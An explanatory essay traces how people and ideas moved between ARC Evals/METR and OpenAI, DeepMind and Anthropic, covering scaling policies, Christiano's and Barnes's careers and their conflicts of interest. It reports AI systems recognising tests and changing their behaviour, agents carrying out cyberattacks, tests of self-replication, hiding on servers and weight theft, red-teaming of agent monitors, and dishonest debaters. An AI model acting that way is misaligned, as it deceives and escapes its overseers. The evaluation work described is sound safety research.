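# Personnel networks linking ARC Evals and METR with frontier lab safety teams

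## The organisations, and how people carry ideas between firms

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems for abilities that could cause severe harm. It began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and became independent in December 2023. Shortly before the split, its staff helped devise the scaling policy, a company's published rule linking the dangerous abilities of its models to the protections it must have in place. Leading AI companies later adopted such policies. The founder of ARC Evals and the main author of the idea had both worked at OpenAI, one of those companies. Their careers are one possible explanation for how competitors came to have similar rules, and pressure from governments, legislators and the press is another.

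### From two laboratories to METR

The most important companies here are the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It became Google DeepMind in 2023, when it merged with another Google research group. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015. Both companies had small alignment teams, which work on making AI systems do what people intend. In 2017, researchers from the two companies published a joint paper on training a program from human judgements of its behaviour. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, was its lead author.

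In 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Christiano had also left OpenAI, and in April of that year he founded ARC to work on alignment theory. Beth Barnes left OpenAI for ARC in 2022 and started ARC Evals there. By March 2023 the project had tested GPT-4 at OpenAI's request. According to METR's *Updates*, ARC Evals announced on 19 September that it would leave ARC, published its description of scaling policies on 26 September, and took the name METR on 4 December. Barnes's staff were therefore still part of ARC when they made the public case for scaling policies.

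### What an evaluator does

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The evaluator needs access to the model, usually from the company that built it, and connects it to software that lets it act as an agent, running commands and using tools over many steps. In the 2023 tests, ARC checked whether GPT-4 could make plans, gather resources, copy itself, hide on a server and carry out phishing attacks. It concluded that the versions of GPT-4 and Claude it had tried did not appear able to replicate on their own and become hard to shut down.

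METR later added a general measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a given model completes successfully half the time. By METR's revised estimates, GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes. In April 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of probably at least 16 hours, which is about the limit of what METR's current tasks can reliably measure.

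METR has since widened its work to include studying whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would detect and contain them. In 2026 its staff tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks. One employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. Another did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, a separate safety organisation. This work puts evaluators in close contact with a company's safety staff without anyone changing jobs, so a list of job moves will miss some of these links. METR also has contact with governments. It gives technical help to the European AI Office, and its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026.

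### What a scaling policy contains

The September 2023 description is still available as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Such a policy specifies how capable a model the company can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling its models until those protections improve. Scaling here includes both larger models and better tools, prompting and fine-tuning that draw more out of an existing one. ARC Evals and Anthropic used the name responsible scaling policy, or RSP.

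ARC Evals thought a good policy needed five components:

- Limits: the specific findings about dangerous abilities that would make further scaling unsafe, or possibly unsafe.
- Protections: the measures a company needs in order to contain catastrophic risks at its present level of ability.
- Evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs that a model is nearing a limit.
- Response: readiness to pause further gains in ability if a model passes a limit and protections cannot improve quickly, and to treat the dangerous model with enough caution in the meantime.
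- Accountability: ways to make sure that the company keeps its commitments, that outsiders can check and criticise, and that nobody changes the policy hastily or out of sight.

METR's bioweapons example shows the link between ability and protection most clearly. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today, but few people have that expertise. A language model that guided a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail would make it common. Suppose tests show that a new model can do this. A user might get help by asking for it, or a thief might copy the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, and run it elsewhere without the company's safeguards.

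A company may deploy the model, even internally, only if usage restrictions, monitoring or training to refuse can prevent misuse very reliably, by its own employees as well as its customers. It may develop further models with the same ability only if its information security is strong enough to keep malicious actors from stealing the weights. Until then, it must secure the existing weights as well as it can. A company with both protections may keep deploying the model, which is desirable in this example because a model with knowledge useful for weapons is likely to have knowledge useful for medicine too.

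The policy sets no fixed limit on a model's capabilities. The permitted level rises as protections improve, and the company has a commercial reason to improve them. But for a model that could cause human extinction, or automate AI research and so quickly lead to one that could, ARC Evals thought the necessary protections might take a long and unpredictable time to invent, and that a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

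The other worked example came from ARC Evals' own speciality, autonomous replication and adaptation, which means an AI agent's ability to gain resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. A system with this ability could act as an unusually flexible computer worm that deceives people as well as exploiting software flaws, and it might grow to millions of copies. Security would also have to guard against the model copying its own weights out of the company's computers. If the ability appeared before the protections were ready, the company could confine the system to extremely secure settings, pause development, or do both. By September 2023 several companies had already committed, in a White House announcement, to test for "self-replication", an early sign that the idea was also reaching companies through government.

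ARC Evals acknowledged weaknesses in the policies. Cautious companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so its text allows a company to continue past its own limits if it judges its rivals' scaling to be unacceptably risky and has exhausted other remedies. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. A sceptic could fairly call this clause a loophole. The policies also depend on tests that give early warning without constant false alarms, and ARC Evals said nobody could be sure of building them. In October 2023, after some readers worried that the text presented voluntary policies as a good substitute for regulation, ARC Evals edited it to say that they were not.

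ARC Evals designed these policies to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development halts only if tests find danger. A company could accept such a policy without sharing ARC Evals' beliefs. METR's plan also counted on experienced people changing employers. It expected regulators to start from companies' existing practices and to have "people to hire" among the employees who had put the policies into practice.

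### Why organisations come to resemble one another

Sociologists had been studying this kind of convergence for decades. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell's 1983 article remains the standard account of why organisations in the same field become so alike. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of that article) attributes the similarity more to the state and the professions than to market competition, and describes three processes. Coercion is pressure from those an organisation depends on, above all governments. Imitation is copying others when nobody knows what works. The normative process works through a shared profession, whose members bring the same training and standards to whichever organisation employs them.

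All three pressures can act on one organisation at once. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells the case of WNET, New York's public television station, which DiMaggio and Powell watched during the Reagan-era budget cuts. The station relied on government money and had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Uncertainty encouraged it to copy its competitors, and staff who moved between companies made their structures more alike. Consultants then advised WNET to replace its small, autonomous departments with a more top-down organisation, and it came to look like any other broadcaster. An observer could not have told from the new organisation chart alone which pressure had produced the change.

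Powell (2023) summarised the theory in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture given forty years after the original. Competition fierce enough to weed out poor performers will by itself make organisations in the same niche similar. Where competition is weaker, they may still converge if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one of three other conditions holds: they share a source of formal or informal regulation, success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or they are sites of active professional projects or certification. In 2023 frontier labs plausibly met all these conditions. Governments were asking for commitments, nobody could say what a successful safety policy looked like, and safety researchers formed a small profession with former colleagues in rival firms. The theory therefore predicts similar policies whether or not the labs shared people.

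In his second thoughts about the article, Powell added two mechanisms to the original list: proselytising (championing and broadcasting an idea) and convening (setting an agenda). ARC Evals was advising several parties on scaling policies and published sample language for each component, so it acted as a champion and as something like a consulting firm. Powell also asked what happens when the mechanisms conflict, for instance when different groups of professionals clash, and when a practice spreads without becoming established. He listed symbolic conformity among the possible results. For example, a company might publish a scaling policy because its peers have one, without sharing the belief behind it, and then let it affect very little.

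The political science term "epistemic community" describes the people involved more closely. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on international policy, defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, criteria for what counts as knowledge, and a policy enterprise. They gain influence when decision makers who do not understand a technical problem ask them to interpret it. If they then gain posts in the administration, their view can become established there.

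The researchers around ARC Evals match much of this description. They feared an AI catastrophe, believed it would come from AI abilities advancing faster than protections, and had a policy to promote. Agreed criteria of knowledge are harder to find, since ARC Evals itself called the science of such evaluations very new. Its staff also disagreed about regulation and about pausing AI development, but such disagreement need not stop them from fitting the description. Adler (1992) studied the experts whose ideas gave rise to the treaty regime limiting defences against ballistic missiles, and suggested that they were several factions with common ground against shared rivals.

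Haas was writing about states, where a scientist advising a ministry can only recommend a policy. An alignment researcher employed by a lab can draft the lab's policy, but executives still decide what to publish and what to obey. Haas accepts a similar limit for governments. He cites a study of the postwar economic settlement in which experts could reach agreement only in areas removed from politics, and concludes that how far any expert network gets its way depends on the distribution of power. The equivalent at a company would be a safety team that could word a policy freely until the policy threatened to delay a product.

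His contributors tried to isolate the experts' influence by comparing the same policymakers over time, and by comparing countries where the expert community was active with countries where it was not. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) criticises most later research for looking narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. A clean comparison is hard here too, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and several are linked to ARC Evals through past employees.

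### Ideas that researchers have tracked between firms

Researchers can do better where there are many firms and adoption leaves a dated record. The best-known case is the poison pill, a defence against hostile takeovers. If a bidder buys more than a set share of a company, the other shareholders can buy new stock at a discount, which shrinks the bidder's stake. In *Agents Without Principles?* (1991), Gerald Davis followed the pill's spread among large American companies in the 1980s and found that a company was more likely to adopt one if it shared directors with companies that already had one.

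Companies may share directors because they already think alike, and would then adopt the same defences whether or not anybody discussed them in a boardroom. Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry later faced a similar problem when they studied whether adopting a pill damages a director's career. They needed variation in adoption that had little to do with the director, the firm or its industry. For each director adopting a pill for the first time, they counted the fellow directors who also sat on the boards of pill-adopting companies in other industries. Looking only at other industries makes it less likely that a common shock, such as a wave of takeovers in one sector, explains both adoptions. Their method relies on Davis's finding, along with later work by Davis and Henrich Greve, that directors on linked boards strongly influence one another.

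Employees also carry knowledge. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut studied patents on important semiconductor inventions, treating each citation by a later patent as a sign that knowledge had spread. They combined the citations with data on patent holders' moves between firms. They found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, especially Silicon Valley, and that engineers who changed employers influenced how it spread locally.

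These findings make it reasonable to expect that former colleagues carried the scaling policy between labs, but they cannot establish that it happened. The spread of poison pills and patented ideas is easier to trace, because a poison pill is a standard legal device that many companies adopted on known dates, and a patent must cite earlier work. Scaling policies are few, their contents vary, and companies don't have to name their sources.

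### Career records, testimony, shared text and timing

Career records, one of four kinds of evidence about METR and the labs, show who worked where and when, and so who could have carried an idea between them. They are usually the easiest evidence to check, but they don't show what anyone said in a meeting or whether a superior listened. They also share a weakness with the boardroom studies, because a lab that already cares about catastrophic risk will hire people who care about it.

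Testimony is more direct evidence of how ideas moved. In its 2023 text, METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design of the policies, and thanks Painter and Holden Karnofsky, a funder and writer on AI risk, for help with framing and language. Such acknowledgements are good evidence of who shaped a document, but weaker evidence of why a company adopted it, since the writers may not know its executives' reasons. Testimony can also be self-interested. METR says that many AI developers have adopted policies built on the approach it prototyped, but it depends on donations and so has reason to see its own influence in those policies.

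Shared text or authorship can show that one document draws on another, especially when both use an unusual term such as "autonomous replication and adaptation". Joint authors must at least have worked together. Shared wording alone does not show whether the language spread through personal contact, because ARC Evals published its sample language on a public website, where a policy officer who had never met Barnes or Christiano could copy it.

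Timing is most useful for ruling out explanations. A law passed after a company published its policy cannot have compelled the company to write that policy, although the expectation of a law might have. Timing helps much less when several possible causes appear together. The first footnote of ARC Evals' text cites earlier public discussions of responsible scaling by Anthropic, a California state senator, and Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary.

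## Paul Christiano: from OpenAI's alignment team to ARC

Paul Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory at Berkeley in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He left in 2021 and founded ARC. Since then he has advised ARC Evals, served as a trustee at Anthropic, tested models for the US government and, in September 2026, joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

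### The 2017 paper with DeepMind

Christiano's best-known work at OpenAI was a joint project with DeepMind, published as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward function, a rule that scores the program's behaviour, such as the points in a game. Nobody has a good rule for a task like scrambling an egg, and a rule that only roughly captures the intention can reward the wrong behaviour. People can often recognise good behaviour when they see it, so the researchers set out to learn the reward from human judgements.

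The program acts in a video game or controls a simulated robot. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A separate neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that fit those choices. If R1 and R2 are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

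e^R1 / (e^R1 + e^R2)

Two clips with equal totals are equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead gives the first clip about a 73% chance. The researchers also allowed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make some mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. While people compare clips, the program trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new clips for them to compare.

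Contractors took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of the program's interactions with its surroundings. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded. The paper lists no employer for the remaining author, Tom Brown. Amodei and Brown later co-founded Anthropic, with Amodei as chief executive. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he co-led a project on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and joined Anthropic in May 2024. Christiano became one of Anthropic's trustees.

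The paper is good evidence that the two alignment teams worked closely together six years before anyone published a scaling policy, but weaker evidence about how ideas spread. Companies later used its method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots. The method made their products more useful, so they had a commercial reason to adopt it regardless of who wrote the paper. They have much less commercial reason to adopt a scaling policy, which may require them to stop development.

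### Founding ARC

Learning from human preferences works only if the person can tell which behaviour is better. Christiano left OpenAI to work on more theoretical questions, including what to do when people can't tell. In December 2021, he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out one of ARC's early research problems, which was how to get a model to report the information it has when the evidence a human sees is misleading.

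At least two OpenAI researchers followed Christiano to ARC. Beth Barnes joined in 2022 to start ARC Evals. Jacob Hilton co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, and by August 2026 he was ARC's vice-president of research. This group was much smaller than the one that left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

Christiano, as head of ARC, advised Barnes's project along with Holden Karnofsky. ARC Evals described itself as largely separate from ARC's other work. In April 2023, Christiano said that ARC was considering an industry standard for AI safety. By mid-2023, ARC Evals was considering safety standards that companies might adopt voluntarily, perhaps with certification for those that complied. Under such standards, a model able to replicate on its own would need strong protection against theft, close monitoring, and evidence that it behaved as its users and developers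 intended. This idea already contained most of a scaling policy, since it tied a dangerous ability to required protections, but ARC Evals was not yet sure that it would set any standards.

### The case for scaling policies

In its September 2023 text, METR credits Christiano and also acknowledges "large numbers of people" who had worked on similar ideas. He was therefore the policy's main designer but probably not its sole inventor. He also led the push to get labs to develop such policies, according to the episode notes for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*.

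In October, Christiano (2023) published his own argument in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought AI developers were not ready for very powerful systems because they lacked the scientific understanding to deploy superhuman AI without considerable risk, and the security even to train it safely. In an ideal world, he thought, the safest course would be to pause immediately. But he considered the risk at the time low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good plan for detecting greater danger and reacting to it. A published policy would state the conditions for a pause, so outsiders could judge whether the plan was adequate.

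He did not think voluntary policies were enough, because some companies would never adopt them, those that did would lack adequate oversight, and the public should demand more safety than companies would choose for themselves. He supported the policies partly because he expected them to make regulation easier. Like ARC Evals, he thought regulators could build on companies' existing practice, and he also expected the policies to lend legitimacy to the idea that serious precautions might be necessary. He said that he would have had significant reservations if he had expected the policies to make regulation harder, and that he was not an expert on regulation.

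Christiano also explained why he was not campaigning only for a pause. He thought a long, global and well-enforced pause that also covered some hardware production would reduce risk more than scaling policies, but was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. A pause on large training runs in the West alone could backfire, he argued, because hardware would keep improving, so development might later catch up very quickly, and some of it would move to countries with laxer rules. He thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already be requiring better protections before companies trained larger models, or limiting how fast training compute could grow.

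Christiano estimated, without offering a calculation, that a very good scaling policy, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. He reasoned that clear signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then lead companies either to manage the danger or to pause. A commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* found the estimate "wild", because much of the outcome depends on how difficult the underlying problem is.

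Another commenter objected to the whole approach, arguing that companies had ignored established methods of risk management, invented their own, and would now lobby governments to enforce them, so that the public would feel safer while scaling continued. Christiano had conceded part of this in the essay, writing that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it imposed a 1% risk of extinction, and that the name might be wrong if it gave a false sense of security. He answered the rest by arguing that publishing the policies gives critics something concrete to attack, and that their criticism can strengthen the case for tougher law.

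Christiano called Anthropic's new policy a significant step in the right direction, but asked for better tests, outside audits and independent oversight of changes. He was a trustee at Anthropic when he wrote this, which is a reason to discount the praise somewhat.

This record shows where much of the idea came from but not why companies accepted it. Christiano wanted "pressure on other developers" to match Anthropic, and his main worry was whether companies would adopt good policies and carry them out. By then he had been away from OpenAI for about two years, and his clearest link to DeepMind was a technical paper from 2017. People who knew him probably considered the proposal because of his past work, but his career doesn't show whether executives would have acted on it without the political attention that AI was receiving in 2023.

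### Posts held at the same time

Several of Christiano's roles overlapped, especially in the second half of 2023.

| Post | Dates | What changed when he took or left it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, eventually running language-model alignment | 2017–2021 | Left to work on theory; signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement |
| Head of ARC | From April 2021; again from August 2026 | Away from ARC during his main period in government |
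| Adviser to ARC Evals | In post by mid-2023 | The project left ARC in December 2023 |
| Advisory board, UK Frontier AI Taskforce | Appointed 2023 | – |
| Trustee, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2023 to April 2024 | Resigned before joining the US government |
| US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | From April 2024 | Head of AI safety at first; one day a week by August 2026 |
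| OpenAI Foundation board | From September 2026 | Stands aside from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job |

Christiano's most awkward combination of roles involved Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people, meant to make the company's directors answerable to more than the shareholders. Formally, the trust can elect directors, eventually a majority of them. Anthropic's executives chose the initial trustees, including Christiano. In the same year, ARC Evals had two company partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. So until ARC Evals became independent that December, the head of the organisation that housed Anthropic's outside evaluator also had a say in who would govern Anthropic. That was a conflict of interest, at least in appearance, although it does not show that anyone softened a test.

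Another trustee, Jason Matheny, ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. He stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible, less direct conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Christiano stayed until April 2024, when he took the government job.

### The dispute over his government appointment

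The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In March 2024, before any announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff members and scientists had threatened to resign if Christiano got the post. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which prioritizes the long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources, so the extent of the opposition is uncertain.

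Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's assigned work, such as assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He also said he understood why the scientists were apprehensive about a programme to evaluate hypothetical risks. He hoped that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, would reconsider the appointment if it would drive out NIST's best scientists. He was less concerned about the speed of the hiring, since a presidential order had set the institute tight deadlines.

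Raimondo went ahead with Christiano's appointment on 16 April. In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, she called the new leadership team "the best in their fields", and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, also welcomed them. Both addressed the team's competence, but staff had reportedly complained about independence. The most relevant step Christiano took on that point was resigning from Anthropic's trust. He has also said that he held no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST. Neither fact would reassure someone who objected to his beliefs about catastrophic risk.

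His duties, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, were to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that raise national security concerns, and to give guidance on conducting them. This was close to the work of the project he had advised at ARC. His role also makes it harder to separate the influence of personal networks from government pressure, because from April 2024 a member of the network was helping to decide what the government tested for.

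### Back at ARC, and on OpenAI's board

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, while continuing to work for the government one day a week. He now spends most of his time on theory. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Better tests might reveal the problem without giving anyone a good way to fix it. ARC is therefore trying to explain mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does, to predict when its behaviour will change. Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

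He also has a personal link to METR, since he is married to Cotra, who now works on its technical staff.

On 9 September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation made him a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. He also sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

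In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimate of that risk was 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He was joining the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify.

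Some of his peers objected. In the discussion under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one announced that he was resigning from Constellation, an AI safety community that he and Christiano both belonged to. He argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety field, and that the new post would commit Christiano to not discussing them honestly. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to speak less freely in public so that they could influence powerful institutions, while others stayed independent.

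In the same discussion, Christiano said publicly for the first time that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company. A commenter quoted a summary in which the agreement also imposed a secret, lifelong duty not to interfere in OpenAI's dealings with staff, suppliers and investors. Christiano disagreed with that legal and practical analysis. Because of the agreement, whatever its exact force, his public restraint about OpenAI after 2021 is hard to read as approval.

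His recent warnings bear on scaling policies, which depend on tests. In lectures in Toronto in November, he said that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour accordingly (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Later that month, speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel that labs should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models' weights and their research secrets (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). ARC Evals had set a similar security condition in 2023. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee he has joined can require OpenAI to take safety measures, including halting a model's release, but the pause he wants would have to come earlier, during research.

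## Beth Barnes and the staff of ARC Evals and METR

Beth Barnes built the organisation that promoted scaling policies, for which Christiano supplied much of the argument. She had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, which links ARC Evals to two of the three main frontier labs. Few of her colleagues before 2026 seem to have had a similar background. Many came from universities, nonprofits and training programmes where people already worried about AI risk.

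### At DeepMind and OpenAI

According to METR's biography of her, Barnes worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on scaling laws for forecasting progress in deep learning. The chief scientist was Shane Legg, a co-author of Christiano's 2017 paper. A scaling law describes how a model's errors fall as developers train it with more data and computing power. If the pattern holds, researchers can estimate how good a larger model will be before building it.

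In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnes wrote that DeepMind restricted its research engineers more than OpenAI did. She had had bad experiences "ostensibly related to not having a PhD", though she allowed that a lack of research ability could also explain them. She also knew of people OpenAI or Anthropic had hired without an undergraduate degree. Safety researchers can therefore change labs for ordinary career reasons, and a CV does not distinguish these moves from ones made out of conviction.

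By 2019 Barnes was at OpenAI, working with Christiano on a team called Reflection-Humans. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's research in the second half of that year. Barnes and Christiano led the research with Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving. The team wanted to know how a non-expert can get correct and helpful answers from experts. Christiano later worked on a version of the same problem at ARC.

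One approach was debate. Two debaters defend different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The hope is that an honest debater can always point to the weak step in a false argument, so the judge has to assess only that step. Barnes ran experiments with human debaters.

Barnes has continued to write about a weakness of debate. A dishonest debater can offer an obfuscated argument, which spreads the probability of error over many steps. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the argument probably fails somewhere. But any single step that an opponent challenges is 99% likely to be correct, so the judge may side with the dishonest debater. Barnes suspects that such arguments are possible only in particular circumstances, which researchers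 might be able to identify.

She also learned from the experiments how badly people can misunderstand a task. In episode 34 of Filan's podcast (2024), she said that surveys often measure something other than what the researcher intended. METR faces the same difficulty, because its time horizons depend on how long human experts take to complete a task. Kwa, an engineer at METR, said its human comparisons cost well over $100,000.

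Chris Painter, now METR's president, also worked on debate at OpenAI in 2019. Barnes described this as part-time contract work with her, and said that before METR he had mostly worked on policy and at Alvea, a biotechnology company. By her account, he was never a central member of OpenAI's safety staff.

Barnes's other duties at OpenAI were closer to her later work. According to METR's biography of her, she helped the company develop safety targets and tested its code models, which write software, for misalignment before release. She therefore already had experience testing unreleased models when she began doing so from outside, and some of ARC Evals' early expertise came from OpenAI.

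### Building ARC Evals

Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start the evaluation project at ARC. She wrote in an early job notice that the new team would create metrics that labs could make commitments around. For example, a company that reached a certain level of capability would not train a larger model "until you've hit alignment threshold Y". This commitment already has the form of a scaling policy, but it requires progress on alignment, while the 2023 text put more weight on security and preventing misuse.

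Barnes told Filan that around late 2022 she, Christiano and Hjalmar Wijk, another member of ARC Evals, began thinking about what labs should commit to. They first considered asking each company for a safety case, an argument that its system was safe enough, which someone would review. Later they leaned towards a common standard that would require specific protections after specific tests.

The labs' circumstances differed so much that a common standard would have needed a long list of exceptions or been far stricter than necessary. So before any lab adopted the proposal, ARC Evals had settled on letting each lab state its own limits, and hoped that general pressure would tighten them over time.

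Barnes thought that the emphasis on limits beyond which a company would stop scaling came mostly from ARC Evals. But she said there was "some amount of independent development" at Anthropic, and she did not know exactly when Christiano had been talking to the company. Her statement about Anthropic is more persuasive than the credit she gave ARC Evals, since she had good reason to present the idea as her own organisation's.

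By July 2024, policy made up about 10% of METR's work. Painter did most of it, and it depended heavily on Painter's contacts. METR encouraged labs to make commitments, gave them feedback and helped them overcome internal obstacles. Barnes had not read DeepMind's policy closely, even though she had once worked there. She knew Anthropic's best because she had been more involved with it. How well she knew a company's policy evidently depended more on her contact with the company while it was writing the policy than on whether she had worked there.

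METR's technical staff also dealt with people at the labs. Some of METR's tests measure whether a model can match a top machine-learning engineer, for example in making a model cheaper to run. To find out whether such a test is fair, METR needs engineers of that standard to try it, and they are scarce. A research engineer from Anthropic tried one and scored nothing, because he or she spent the whole time on an ambitious solution that didn't work.

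ARC Evals recruited mainly from the AI safety community around Berkeley. Barnes wrote that the biggest single source was the community Redwood Research had built through its training programmes and hiring. Three employees and two people on work trials had come from there. ARC Evals also borrowed office space at Constellation while it was getting started. Barnes warned that she was "socially very close with Redwood" and so not impartial about it.

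Emma Abele started working with Barnes in March 2023 and helped turn the project into an independent nonprofit. She has been on leave since February 2025 but still advises METR and sits on its board.

### Barnes's remaining ties to OpenAI

When Barnes left OpenAI, she signed a secret exit agreement that, like Christiano's, included a promise not to disparage the company. In 2024 she described it in a comment on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. Lawyers had since told her that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. When she signed, she assumed that OpenAI could not possibly mean to sue her for saying something true or reasonable.

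OpenAI later emailed her to say it would release her from this promise and from another not to solicit, which in an employment agreement usually means not recruiting the company's staff. It had released some other people from the whole agreement, but did not do so for her. The legal force of the email was unclear, because the original agreement required both parties to sign any change. The promise not to solicit could have been awkward for Barnes, since her former colleagues were natural recruits for the organisation she was building, but she did not mention any hire that it had prevented.

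OpenAI does not appear to have singled her out. Kelsey Piper, a journalist in touch with about half a dozen former employees, was confident that the company had released most of the people who signed.

Barnes also owned OpenAI equity, and in September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of it. OpenAI allowed sales only intermittently, and it had refused to let her donate the equity directly or give it to another employee. In 2023 she sold all her equity to reduce any real or perceived conflict of interest with METR's work.

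Barnes may well have still owned some OpenAI equity when ARC Evals tested GPT-4, since it had finished those tests by March 2023. The pledge reduced her financial stake but didn't remove it, because she could still keep up to $20 of every $100 the equity gained. A reassuring test result was good for OpenAI, so any equity she still owned gave her a conflict of interest, though a much smaller one than she would have had without the pledge.

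There is some evidence that the tests were not too lenient. Barnes told Filan that ARC Evals had forecast how often the public would get GPT-4 to do things the staff had thought impossible, and that the actual number was at the low end of what they expected. This is her account of her own team's work, but users all over the world were trying to get more out of the model, so a large oversight would have been hard to hide.

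### What keeps critics quiet

Barnes could not recall ever making a decision out of fear of a financial penalty. She thought signing the agreement probably had some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises so that labs would trust her with confidential information. But she believed that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of labs beyond a few trusted people, and she blamed three other things for this.

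- Confidentiality agreements prohibit any criticism based on what someone saw inside a company. A promise not to disparage therefore matters only for criticism based on public information.
- Labs have informal power. They can become less keen to collaborate, enforce confidentiality more strictly, fire a critic's colleagues or make their lives harder, or lie to other employees about the critic's conduct.
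- Many researchers want to be neutral experts and do not want to become campaigners.

The informal power of labs probably affects METR more than it affects most former employees. An evaluator needs companies to share their models, and a company that dislikes what it hears can become less helpful without breaking any agreement. Barnes's sale of her equity and her release from her promise did not change this.

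Others in the same discussion argued about whether a secret promise should disqualify someone from evaluating a company. Critics pointed out that the public cannot tell an evaluator who has nothing bad to say from one who has agreed not to say it. One former signatory replied that evaluators already have a good reason not to disparage companies, since doing so could make them look partisan, which would mean the promise changes little.

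Another participant proposed a stricter test for calling such a promise a serious breach of trust. Someone would have to show that the evaluator was in a position to judge OpenAI, said something bland about the company, and was hiding something damaging because of the agreement rather than ordinary confidentiality. That test is fair for accusing a person of wrongdoing but too demanding for deciding what should be disclosed, because outsiders can hardly gather such evidence while the agreement is secret. People who read ARC Evals' findings on GPT-4 in 2023 would have wanted to know about the agreement, whether or not it affected the findings.

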